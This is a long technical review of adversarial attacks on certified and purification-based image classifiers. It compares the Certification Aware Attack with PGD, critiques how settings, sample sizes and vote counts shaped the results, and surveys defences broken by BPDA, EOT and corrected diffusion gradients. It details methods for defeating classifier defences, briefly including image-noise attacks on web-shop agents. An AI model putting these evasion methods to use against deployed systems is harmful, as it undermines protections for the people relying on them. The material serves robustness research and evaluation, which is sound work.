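Suppose the boundary is 2.0 away in a straight line and the certificate at each point covers 40% of the remaining distance. With δ = 0.1, each step covers 44% of the remaining distance. After seven steps the image is within 0.035 of the boundary, and an eighth step at a minimum length of 10/255, or 0.039, crosses it. PGD with steps of 20/255 would need 26 steps. This advantage depends on ε_max, because the first step in this example is 0.88 long, and with ε_max = 20/255 the attack would start no faster than PGD.

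Once the attack has found an adversarial example with its own certificate, it moves straight back towards the original image. The classifier gives the same wrong class throughout the certified ball around each adversarial example, so a step that stays just inside the ball shrinks the perturbation and keeps the image misclassified. However, the attack can never switch to a different wrong class, even if another one has a closer boundary. Cullen and colleagues expected this restriction to do most harm on ImageNet, which has 999 wrong classes for each image, but concluded that the attack's efficiency more than made up for it.

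The attacker can calculate the radius from the class probabilities and σ, so it doesn't need to be published. In some of their tests, even a guess at σ that was 50% too high gave smaller perturbations. They therefore recommend releasing only the predicted class. The same idea works with deterministic certificates. They report an advantage over PGD on a small MNIST network certified by interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through each layer, although they didn't fully tune either attack. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) extend the security argument and warn that users may read too much into the word "guaranteed".

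### Small images and photographs

For the main experiments, Cullen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 base classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at two noise levels. They compared their attack with PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and AutoAttack, all aimed at the smoothed classifier. An attack succeeded only if the new class won confidently, meaning that the lower confidence bound on its share exceeded the upper bound on the runner-up's. Abstentions and changes in the top class that did not meet this criterion were not counted as successes.

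The table gives the final results. "Excess" is the median percentage by which a successful perturbation exceeded the image's certified radius, so an excess of 100% means the perturbation was twice the radius.

| Data set | Attack | Success, σ = 0.5 | Median norm | Excess | Success, σ = 1.0 | Median norm | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certification Aware | 90% | 2.02 | 82% | 97% | 2.23 | 90% |
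| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% | 99% | 2.62 | 123% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 93% | 5.46 | 364% | 95% | 5.36 | 380% |
| MNIST | AutoAttack | 92% | 5.44 | 393% | 97% | 5.65 | 386% |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 9% | 14.43 | 2,417% | 51% | 17.10 | 2,143% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certification Aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 96% | 1.26 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 99% | 1.46 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 98% | 3.13 | 432% | 99% | 3.65 | 352% |
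| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 94% | 4.00 | 493% | 91% | 5.61 | 492% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 88% | 2.44 | 504% | 98% | 3.42 | 462% |
| ImageNet | Certification Aware | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 52% | 1.43 | 157% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 91% | 3.42 | 188% |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 33.22 | 4,747% | 56% | 32.42 | 3,451% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 56% | 2.89 | 654% | 71% | 4.98 | 647% |

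On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two leading attacks, PGD and the Certification Aware Attack, both succeed on nearly every image. The Certification Aware Attack's perturbations are 7% to 15% smaller at the median. On ImageNet, its perturbations are 44% and 58% smaller than PGD's, but it fails on far more images.

The medians leave out failed attacks, which makes an attack that fails often look better. At σ = 1.0 the Certification Aware Attack succeeded on 52% of the photographs. If each failure counted as a very large perturbation, its median over all photographs would rise from 1.43 to close to the largest perturbation it found. PGD's median would rise only slightly above 3.42. Without the full distribution, we can't tell which attack would then have the smaller median.

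The same problem affects another of the paper's measures, the share of images on which an attack found the smallest adversarial example. For the Certification Aware Attack on ImageNet, this was 84% at σ = 0.5 and 63% at σ = 1.0. The 63% can't be a share of all the images that at least one attack broke. PGD alone broke 91% of images, and 63% of 91% is 57%, which is more than the Certification Aware Attack broke in total. According to the formula in an appendix, the denominator counts only images that every attack broke. The measure therefore shows that the Certification Aware Attack is very good at making perturbations small on the easier images, but it shows little about the others.

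The Carlini–Wagner results on ImageNet look like a failed optimisation. The attack is designed to minimise the perturbation norm, yet it returned perturbations with norms of about 33, while two other attacks found adversarial examples with norms between 1 and 4 for many photographs. Its low success rate is therefore weak evidence about the loss surface. AutoAttack has no ImageNet results. It took about 27 seconds per image even on MNIST, and Cullen and colleagues ruled out a wider search of its settings because of the computation required.

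### How far success depended on settings

The success rates in the table depend partly on how Cullen and colleagues chose the settings. For the Certification Aware Attack, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, they tested a grid of settings and reported one. If any settings succeeded on more than 90% of images, they chose the one of these with the smallest excess. Otherwise, they chose the setting with the highest success rate. They therefore call the success rate a control parameter and do not rank the attacks by it.

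On ImageNet, this rule selects the two PGD rows by different criteria, so they are not directly comparable. At σ = 1.0, PGD passed the 90% mark, and the table shows the setting with the smallest perturbations above that mark. At σ = 0.5 it did not, and the table shows the setting with the highest success rate, regardless of perturbation size. A tiny change in success rate near 90% could have changed which criterion applied.

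The grids themselves were modest:

- PGD had ten step lengths, from 1/255 to 200/255.
- Carlini–Wagner had seven values of the constant that weighs misclassification against the norm, from 0.00001 to 3.
- The Certification Aware Attack had 60 combinations, but only four values of ε_max: 20/255, 40/255, 100/255 and 1.

Comparing the two versions of the work shows how much the settings may matter. These are the PGD results on the data sets at either end of the size range:

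| Data set | σ | Success, 2023 | Success, 2024 | Median norm, 2023 | Median norm, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 51% | 91% | 1.81 | 2.17 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 68% | 99% | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 59% | 82% | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 46% | 91% | 1.68 | 3.42 |

Success and perturbation size rose together in every row, as one would expect if the later attacks could travel farther. Some of the rise in the median perturbation size is automatic, because images that only a longer attack can break add large perturbations to the calculation. The change isn't limited to photographs, as PGD's success on MNIST at σ = 0.5 rose by 40 points.

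Chance is unlikely to explain the increases in attack success. If each ImageNet rate came from 50 independent photographs, the rise from 46% to 91% would be more than five standard errors, and the rise from 59% to 82% about two and a half. The comparison between versions is not a controlled experiment, so new base classifiers might account for part of the increases. But the architecture, data and noise levels were the same, and retraining alone is unlikely to have doubled an attack's success rate.

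Cullen and colleagues also attribute their own attack's weak ImageNet results to its settings. They suggest that the range of settings they tried may need changing for images of that size and complexity. ε_max had the largest effect on the trade-off between success and perturbation size, and they think exploring it further would probably be critical for raising ImageNet success. They give no other cause, and they didn't run the wider search that would confirm this one.

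Their supplementary CIFAR-10 experiment supports them. They attacked a 110-layer ResNet trained with MACER, a method that rewards large certified radii. The Certification Aware Attack succeeded on 100% of images at σ = 0.25, 77% at σ = 0.5 and 59% at σ = 1.0, while PGD succeeded on at least 95% at each σ. The attack can therefore fall behind PGD in the same way on 32 × 32 pixel images, so the number of pixels cannot fully explain the ImageNet results.

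The certificates in that experiment were tiny. Dividing the median perturbation by one plus the median excess gives a typical radius of only 0.01 to 0.04, comparable to the attack's minimum step. An attack that sizes its steps from such certificates starts at a crawl, which would explain why it fell behind PGD. (The small radii are themselves strange, since MACER is supposed to enlarge them. A badly trained classifier or a problem in certification could also have distorted the comparison.)

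### Did more noise make attacks easier?

Cullen and colleagues predicted that a larger σ would make adversarial examples easier to find, because it makes the gradients smoother. They then measured a small increase in the size of their adversarial examples relative to the certificates, and concluded that looser certificates had offset the easier search.

The results are more mixed than that summary suggests. For the Certification Aware Attack, the excess rose from 82% to 90% on MNIST and from 127% to 157% on ImageNet, and stayed at 56% on CIFAR-10. PGD's excess rose on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but fell on ImageNet, from 211% to 188%. DeepFool's excess fell on all three data sets.

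Success rates fit the prediction better, rising with σ in 12 of the 14 combinations of attack and data set. The exceptions were AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and the Certification Aware Attack on ImageNet. The DeepFool results are the most useful because its settings were not chosen using the 90% rule. Its success rate rose from 9% to 51% on MNIST, from 88% to 98% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 71% on ImageNet.

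Even so, I don't think the experiment isolates the effect of smoother gradients. Each noise level had its own trained base classifier, and the experiment counted only images that this classifier got right, so the images differed as well. Perturbations also grew in absolute size in 12 of the 14 combinations, and an attack with no limit on its norm can succeed more often by making larger changes to the image.

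In the 2023 version, doubling σ lowered PGD's success on ImageNet from 59% to 46%, but in the 2024 version it raised PGD's success from 82% to 91%. The apparent effect of noise reversed in the same comparison, which strengthens the case for caution. An attack's limited reach would produce this reversal. If more noise moves boundaries outwards, an attack with short steps will miss more of them, while one with long steps can still benefit from steadier gradients.

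### What the success curves plot

Cullen and colleagues present two kinds of success curve, and each can contain steps for reasons unrelated to the loss surface.

One kind of plot shows the smallest average excess an attack can achieve at a given success rate. Each setting on the grid gives one pair of values, and the curve joins the best pairs. PGD's ImageNet curve therefore has at most ten points, and fewer if some settings are worse than others on both success rate and excess. There is no data between neighbouring points. The excess axis is labelled only up to 1,000%, below the 3,451% and 4,747% of the Carlini–Wagner settings chosen for ImageNet.

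Across all three data sets, they describe the relationship as "quasi-exponential", with the excess growing ever faster as the success rate rises. They attribute this partly to the range of settings, which includes attacks large enough to erase everything recognisable in the image and so, they write, almost guaranteed to succeed. But on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, no PGD setting succeeded on more than 90% of photographs, and the one they selected failed on 18%. If the longest steps did erase the image, the attacks probably didn't fail because they moved too short a distance.

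The other kind of curve shows the attack proportion, the share of correctly classified images for which an attack has found an adversarial example smaller than a given norm. A dotted line gives the same quantity for the certificates, which is the highest proportion any attack could reach. The curves cannot fall, and a flat stretch means the attack found no examples of that size.

Each row of the results table gives, for one setting, the share of photographs broken within a particular norm. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, half of PGD's successes had norms of at most 2.05, so that setting broke about 41% of photographs within that norm. The Certification Aware Attack broke about 31% within a norm of 1.14. A curve that uses the best setting at each norm may lie above these points but not below them.

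The paper's text does not describe these curves as stepped or discuss what a jump would mean. No published review or later work appears to settle the question. The possible causes below therefore rest mostly on the published settings and arithmetic.

### Reach, grids and overshoot

Cullen and colleagues give PGD's step lengths on the usual scale from 0 to 1, but not the number of steps, so its reach is unknown. If there were 100 steps, the reach would be:

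| Step length | Reach after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.39 |
| 4/255 | 1.57 |
| 8/255 | 3.14 |
| 10/255 | 3.92 |
| 20/255 | 7.84 |
| 50/255 | 19.6 |
| 200/255 | 78.4 |

An attack with a reach of 0.39 can't break any photograph with a certified radius above 0.39, even with perfect gradients. The next two settings reach 1.57 and 3.14, and the median distance PGD needed at σ = 0.5 was 2.05, which lies between them. Success could therefore jump sharply from one setting to the next because most boundaries lie between the two reaches. Imperfect gradients would move the jump to longer steps. At an average cosine of 0.25, a nominal reach of 7.84 gives only 1.96 of useful progress.

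The jump looks more abrupt than it is because the grid is coarse. The reach quadruples from the first setting to the second and doubles from the second to the third. With 30 settings instead of ten, the same attack might show a steady increase, so a jump between two points on a trade-off curve is not evidence of a jump in the underlying relationship.

Longer steps also overshoot the boundary. An attack that moved in a straight line in steps of 200/255, or 0.78, and stopped at its first success could only produce perturbations with norms of 0.78, 1.57 or 2.35. If the boundaries were evenly spread, the attack proportion would still jump at those norms, and the attack would overshoot by about 0.39 on average.

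After its first success, the Certification Aware Attack moves back towards the original image, which removes most of the overshoot. Cullen and colleagues' version of PGD does not do this, so some of the difference in perturbation size may come from moving back rather than from using certificates during the search. A simple bisection along the line back to the original image would give PGD the same benefit.

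The two attacks may also have used different amounts of computation. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the median time was 4.5 seconds for the Certification Aware Attack and 51 seconds for PGD. Cullen and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for an attacker who wants speed. But if an iteration takes about as long in both attacks, theirs ran far fewer iterations on a typical photograph, and more might have broken some of the remaining 37%.

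### Few images

Cullen and colleagues aimed to choose settings using 500 random images, but PGD and Carlini–Wagner required so much computation on ImageNet that they used only 50. With 50 images, each image accounts for two percentage points of the success rate, and a rate of 82% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points.

The final rates may not all come from exactly 50 images. No whole number out of 50 rounds to 91%, but 30 out of 33 and 455 out of 500 both do. The denominator could be larger than 50, or smaller, since the success rate counts only images that the classifier originally got right.

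Small samples also affect the choice of settings. Suppose that a PGD setting truly succeeds on 85% of photographs. In a sweep of 50 it would still pass the 90% mark about 11% of the time, and the rule would then treat it as a high-success setting. A setting with a true rate of 90% would pass only 43% of the time. (Comparisons between settings are steadier than these figures suggest if every setting ran on the same photographs.)

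Chance gaps between perturbation norms can look like plateaus in the attack-proportion curves. If the norms of 41 successful perturbations are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 8, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.2, but the largest is typically about 0.8, long enough that a reader could easily mistake the flat stretch for a feature of the classifier.

Another revision of the 2024 text gives a rough idea of how stable the ImageNet results were. In it, Cullen and colleagues report the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 results as in the final paper. Their ImageNet success rates are 65% and 55% for their own attack and 81% and 92% for PGD, all within three points of the final rates. The share of smallest examples differs much more, at 74% and 54% in that revision and 84% and 63% in the final table. The 54% also appears in the final paper's text, where it contradicts the table and looks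 like a leftover.

### Confident success with a finite vote

The definition of success and the certificates both depend on a limited number of votes. The ImageNet experiments used 600 votes per image, one for each noisy copy, compared with 1,500 elsewhere in the work. Cullen and colleagues use Goodman's confidence intervals at the 0.5% level, which are wide enough to hold for all classes at once. If the intervals are corrected for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a class competing with one other needs about 59% of the 600 votes to win at that confidence level, compared with about 54.5% of 1,500 votes when there are ten classes.

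The difference matters a lot near a boundary. With the ImageNet figures, the band around a flat boundary where neither class wins confidently is about 0.47σ wide, or 0.24 at σ = 0.5 and 0.47 at σ = 1.0. Inside this band the certified radius is zero, so the Certification Aware Attack takes its minimum step. With ε_min = 1/255, it would need about 60 steps to cross the band at σ = 0.5 and 120 at σ = 1.0. An attack limited to 100 steps could therefore cross the boundary and still count as a failure because it ran out of steps inside the band.

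ImageNet's many classes can widen the band further. If the top class has 30% of 600 votes and the runner-up 20%, their intervals overlap and neither class wins. Very large perturbations may produce this situation, because nothing in a ruined image leads the base classifier to favour any one class. This could explain why some photographs withstood every PGD setting. The smoothed classifier may have stopped predicting the right class without confidently predicting a wrong one.

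Taking only 600 votes also caps the certified radius. By the same calculation, the radius is at most 1.83σ, or 0.92 at σ = 0.5, and every photograph with a unanimous vote gets exactly that radius. The dotted line for the certificates therefore jumps at 0.92 solely because of the number of votes. The Certification Aware Attack would also use the same first step size for all those photographs, which could make its successes cluster.

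The cap also inflates the excess. Suppose a photograph has a unanimous vote and an adversarial example at distance 2.0. At σ = 0.5, the excess is 119% with 600 votes, but would be 66% with the cap for ten classes and 1,500 votes. It could be as low as 5% with the 100,000 votes and simpler bound that Cohen and colleagues used. Part of the difference in excess between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the vote rather than the classifier. *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* shows that comparisons using another popular measure also depend strongly on the certification budget.

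### Flat regions, clipping and real geometry

Where the loss surface is flat, sampling error can dominate the gradient, so that successive steps largely cancel. A hundred steps of 20/255 in random directions move an image only about 0.8 from its starting point, compared with 7.8 in a straight line. The attack would fail on photographs in these flat regions but succeed quickly on those with a usable starting gradient, so the success curve would rise early and then level off.

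A nearly unanimous vote is a particular problem for the Certification Aware Attack, because it gives the largest certificate, and so the longest step, where the gradient is least reliable. At σ = 0.5, the first step could be almost 1.0 long in a poor direction. Cullen and colleagues did not report vote shares for the photographs their attack failed to break, so there is no direct evidence of how often this happened.

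Clipping pixels to the valid range probably isn't the main problem on ImageNet. Clipping shortens a step when the step would make a black pixel darker or a white pixel brighter. If such pixels carry half of the gradient's squared length, the step loses 29% of its length, which could in principle stop an attack on photographs with large black or overexposed areas. But a step of 20/255 spread evenly over a photograph changes each value by only a twentieth of a brightness level, so clipping affects only pixels at the very edge of the range. The attacks also did well on MNIST, where most pixels are pure black.

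Finally, the steps could be real if many photographs had their nearest boundaries at about the same distance. Any good attack would then break few of them below that distance and many just above it. This is theoretically possible, and averaging over noise might make it more likely by removing boundary irregularities much smaller than σ. But the published medians show no common distance. For the two strongest attacks on ImageNet, they are 1.14 and 2.05 at σ = 0.5, though over different sets of photographs.

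### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes could operate at once, but they leave different traces:

| Possible cause | What one would see | Run that would expose it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Failed attacks are still making progress when they stop | Double the number of steps at the same step length | Cullen and colleagues blame the range of settings; the link to reach is an inference |
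| Coarse grid | Jumps occur only between neighbouring settings | Add settings in the gaps | Grid documented, effect inferred |
| Overshoot | Norms bunch at multiples of the step length | Bisect back to the boundary after each success | Inferred |
| Few images | Jumps move when the photographs change | Repeat on 500 new photographs | Sample size documented, effect on the curves inferred |
| Finite vote | Many failures end with no confident winner | Repeat the vote on the final images with 100,000 copies | Success rule documented, effect inferred |
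| Flat regions | Failures start from unanimous votes and wander | Restart the failures with many more copies per step | Inferred |
| Clipping | Actual steps are much shorter than nominal ones | Record both lengths, and repeat without clipping as a check | Clipping documented, effect inferred |
| Real geometry | The jump stays at one norm for different attacks and photographs | Repeat with other attacks, finer settings and new photographs | Inferred |

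The best-supported explanation is that the settings limited the attack's movement. It fits the joint rise in success and perturbation size between the two versions, the change of sign in the effect of noise, and Cullen and colleagues' own explanation. The small sample must also make the PGD and Carlini–Wagner curves somewhat ragged, as it would for any classifier. My best guess is that the finite vote explains the photographs that PGD could not break at σ = 0.5 with any step length. This would be easy to check by repeating the vote on the final images and counting how many still received the correct label.

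## Case reports: defences whose robustness was an artefact

A defence can appear robust only because the attack used to test it was weak. Since 2018, researchers have retested many published defences with better gradients and found that much of the reported accuracy under attack disappeared.

Most of these tests limit the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which allows up to 6.1. Accuracies below are for attacked images unless otherwise noted.

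### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. They divided the failures into three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the string unchanged, just as a small change to an image usually leaves a vote count unchanged. The designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by using the real encoding on the forward pass and a continuous ramp on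 the backward pass, a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The original results had included a warning sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, so an attack with no access to the defence's gradients had done better than the white-box attack.

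Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random. One ImageNet defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and it kept 32.8% accuracy, but the attack had overfitted to that set. They considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible. EOT over the whole range of patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

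Gradients vanish or explode when a defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times, because it then behaves like an extremely deep network. PixelDefend used a generative model to rewrite each image as a more probable one before classification, and its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They had ruled out an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues ran the rewriting step normally on the forward pass, treated it as the identity function on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 9%.

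Not every defence in the study fell. A network trained on PGD examples kept 47%, in line with its designers' claims.

### Rough surfaces and the attacker's own smoothing

EOT averages over a defence's randomness at one image, but the loss surface can be rough even if the defence is not random. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) plots slices of the surface for six defences. Four add random noise inside the network. The other two are deterministic: k-WTA replaces the ReLU with a discontinuous function, and Anti-Adversaries makes the loss jump by putting an extra layer in front of the network. In these plots, all six surfaces were rough, whereas the surface for an undefended ResNet-18 was smooth.

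Their attack draws m points around the current image and follows the average of the gradients there:

(1/m) Σᵢ ∇L(x + ηᵢ), with ηᵢ drawn from N(0, s²I)

This estimates the slope of the loss after convolution with a Gaussian, which also makes a smoothed classifier's probabilities smooth. They used 16 points and s = 0.05. A much smaller s put the points too close together to smooth anything, and a much larger one put them too far from the image to be informative.

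The deterministic defences provide the cleanest test, because they have no randomness to average away. Ten steps of the new attack take 160 gradient computations, not many more than the 100 in a plain PGD run of 100 steps. The results on CIFAR-10 and the ten-class Imagenette were:

| Data set | Defence | Plain PGD, 100 steps | With smoothing, 10 steps | With smoothing, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
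| CIFAR-10 | k-WTA | 48.2% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Anti-Adversaries | 43.6% | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Imagenette | k-WTA | 52.0% | 33.6% | 28.3% |
| Imagenette | Anti-Adversaries | 57.1% | 44.8% | 39.4% |

In three of the four rows, the short attack with smoothing did much better than the long one without it, so the benefit doesn't come only from extra computation. The accuracies left after the attack are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

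The result for k-WTA is slightly surprising, because averaging gradients gives the slope of the averaged loss only if the loss has no jumps. Backpropagation ignores the jumps in k-WTA, as it ignores those in a hard vote. Presumably the slopes between k-WTA's jumps still pointed broadly uphill.

For the random defences, Eustratiadis and colleagues combined the new attack with EOT. Against SE-SNN, which adds noise just before the network's last layer, 16 EOT samples alone reduced accuracy from 46.6% to 39.5%, 16 smoothing points alone reduced it to 39.7%, and both together reduced it to 21.3%. They conclude that the two kinds of averaging are complementary, which is plausible. But the combination takes 256 gradients per step, and they tried at most 32 samples of either kind alone, so some of the further drop in accuracy may come just from averaging more gradients.

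A smoothed classifier takes a vote over the labels from many noisy runs to keep its prediction stable, while an attacker can average gradients over many noisy runs to find a direction that increases the loss. A defence that adds noise but answers from a single run has none of the stability of a vote, and an attacker can still average its gradients.

Certified ImageNet classifiers, however, typically use noise with a σ of 0.25 to 1.0, at least five times the attacker's 0.05. Smoothing has therefore already removed the fine roughness that this attack is designed to overcome. If an attack on a smoothed classifier stalls, the cause is more likely to be too little slope or too few noise samples than a jagged surface.

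*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a striking degree of gradient masking in a fully differentiable model, even though the model has no randomness or image compression to interfere with its gradients.

Defences that add noise without a vote continue to appear. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages. With Gaussian noise added to the image, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who did not know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it and averaged over just two noise draws per step reduced accuracy to 12.1%. The 12.1% is based on the worst result from several attacks on each page, so part of the drop comes from the extra attempts.

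### A multi-resolution ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a 2024 defence, makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and stacks them into one input. A rule called CrossMax then combines predictions from several layers of the network by normalising the scores and returning the third-highest score for each class. Its designers reported strong results under AutoAttack and pointed out that attacks on the model produced recognisable features of the target class, which suggested that its gradients were meaningful.

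Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found a loss surface full of sharp spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother. Averaging over them restored the broad shape but left small spikes. Zhang and colleagues then built up an attack in stages, on 100 images from each data set:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
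|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, optimised on a copy with a plain mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more EOT samples, retuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD probably beat AutoAttack because a long run averages over some of the randomness by itself, as Gao and colleagues found for older defences. But averaging can't repair a gradient that another part of the defence has damaged, and removing CrossMax improved the attack more. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, while adding EOT afterwards lowered it by only 5 more.

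The result also weakens the argument that recognisable gradients indicate robustness, because the pictures here looked good on a model with almost no robustness. Kaur and colleagues had already shown with their pictures that recognisable gradients are a rough guide at best.

The first version of this evaluation, titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, contained a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the stated limit. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the limit at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, in which the defence still fails, but the bug shows that a faulty attack can make a defence look weaker than it is.

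### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification, like the certified method of Carlini and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to remove added Gaussian noise before classification. Unlike that method, it usually denoises in many small steps and classifies a single purified image instead of taking a vote.

Backpropagation through all those steps needs a lot of memory, so early evaluations approximated the gradient. DiffPure is the best-known purifier, and its designers used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and so depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead backpropagated directly through a denoising process with fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, their PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8%,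 compared with 74.4% under the adjoint method. AutoAttack, the standard benchmark attack, was much too weak here, leaving accuracy at 63.6%.

The earlier evaluation of GDMP, a similar purifier, used BPDA and treated the purifier as if it did nothing on the backward pass. This left 75.6% accuracy, which better gradients reduced to 24.1%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers the explanation that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the approximate gradient does not match what the purifier does. The approximation is reasonable for JPEG compression and simple filters, which barely change an image.

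The weak attack also hid a flaw in GDMP's design. GDMP uses guidance, which pulls the purified image back towards the input to preserve its content. Under BPDA, guidance barely changed accuracy, which was 75.2% without it and 75.6% with it. Under Lee and Kim's attack, accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with the standard kind and 6.9% with another kind, probably because guidance carries the attacker's changes past the noise meant to mask them. The theorem for smoothed classifiers wouldn't cover such a system either, because part of the input reaches the classifier without noise.

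Later evaluations reached similar figures for DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% with full gradients, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found that both purifiers do worse than their designers claimed.

Code that computes the full gradient can still contain bugs. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found problems in every earlier implementation they checked. Rounding could make the backward pass run the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass, and no implementation included the gradient that flows through guidance. That omission invalidated the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, because the whole gradient with respect to the input was missing. Its reported accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.8% under a majority vote,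 and to 2.7% when a single wrong run counted as a failure.

Many earlier evaluations had also purified the final image only once, which says little about how often a random defence fails. Kassis and colleagues tested ten purified copies of each image. On 256 CIFAR-10 images they found:

| Defence | Gradient | No copy misclassified | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
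| DiffPure | Full, earlier code | 36.9% | not tested |
| DiffPure | Full, corrected | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| GDMP | Full, earlier code | 31.1% | not tested |
| GDMP | Full, corrected | 7.0% | 16.8% |

The column for no misclassified copies sets a very harsh standard, because the attack tests ten copies at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error. An image therefore has up to 1,000 chances to fail. If each copy had a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, about 63% of images would fail by luck. The majority vote is a fairer measure of whether the attack has found a real weakness. By that measure, the attack still cuts DiffPure's accuracy to less than half of the 91% it achieves on clean images.

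Kassis and colleagues also describe a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. It reduced accuracy under majority voting to 3.1% or less for every classifier they tested. It replaces the limit on each pixel with a limit on a measure of visual similarity, so its results show a separate weakness and don't correct the earlier ℓ∞ figures.

Researchers also disagree about whether averaging itself misleads an attacker. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that averaging gradients over all purification runs makes EOT ineffective, and proposed attacking only the vulnerable runs. When Kassis and colleagues repeated the comparison with corrected gradients, the selective attack left DiffPure with 38.3% majority-vote accuracy, against 39.5% for the ordinary attack, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, the selective attack did clearly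 worse, leaving 25.4% accuracy compared with 16.8% for the ordinary attack. Much of the apparent problem with averaging therefore seems to have come from incorrect gradients.

New purifiers are still evaluated with AutoAttack, the weaker test. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports a record 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack and claims that its method does not depend on gradient obfuscation. That may be true, but AutoAttack overstated DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17 points compared with PGD+EOT, so the record alone is weak evidence for the claim.

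### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) raises the same question about training small image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network guesses a class for each training image, and only correct guesses change its weights. Half of the guesses are uniformly random, and the rest are sampled from the network's predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% for the same network after ordinary training.

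The two training methods are similar. Averaged over the random guesses, the new rule is ordinary cross-entropy with each image's gradient multiplied by 0.05 + 0.5p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Images the network already gets right count up to eleven times as much as those it gets badly wrong. There is no obvious reason for this weighting to move the decision boundaries much farther from the images.

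The other attacks suggest that the new classifier is less robust than its 56% accuracy under PGD implied. PGD had full access to the classifier's gradients, yet adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced its accuracy much further, to 8.3%. The first stage of AutoAttack left the new classifier with 16.7% accuracy and the ordinary network with 15.4%. After all the stages, the figures were 12.0% and 11.6%. Zou and colleagues accept that the training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

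They attribute the difficulty to a flatter surface with smaller and less stable gradients. The evidence is stronger for the instability than for the flatness. Before an attack, the new classifier's gradients were only about 10% shorter on average. The gradients became much shorter during PGD, about 0.1 against 0.6, but this version of PGD normalises its steps, so shorter gradients don't slow it down.

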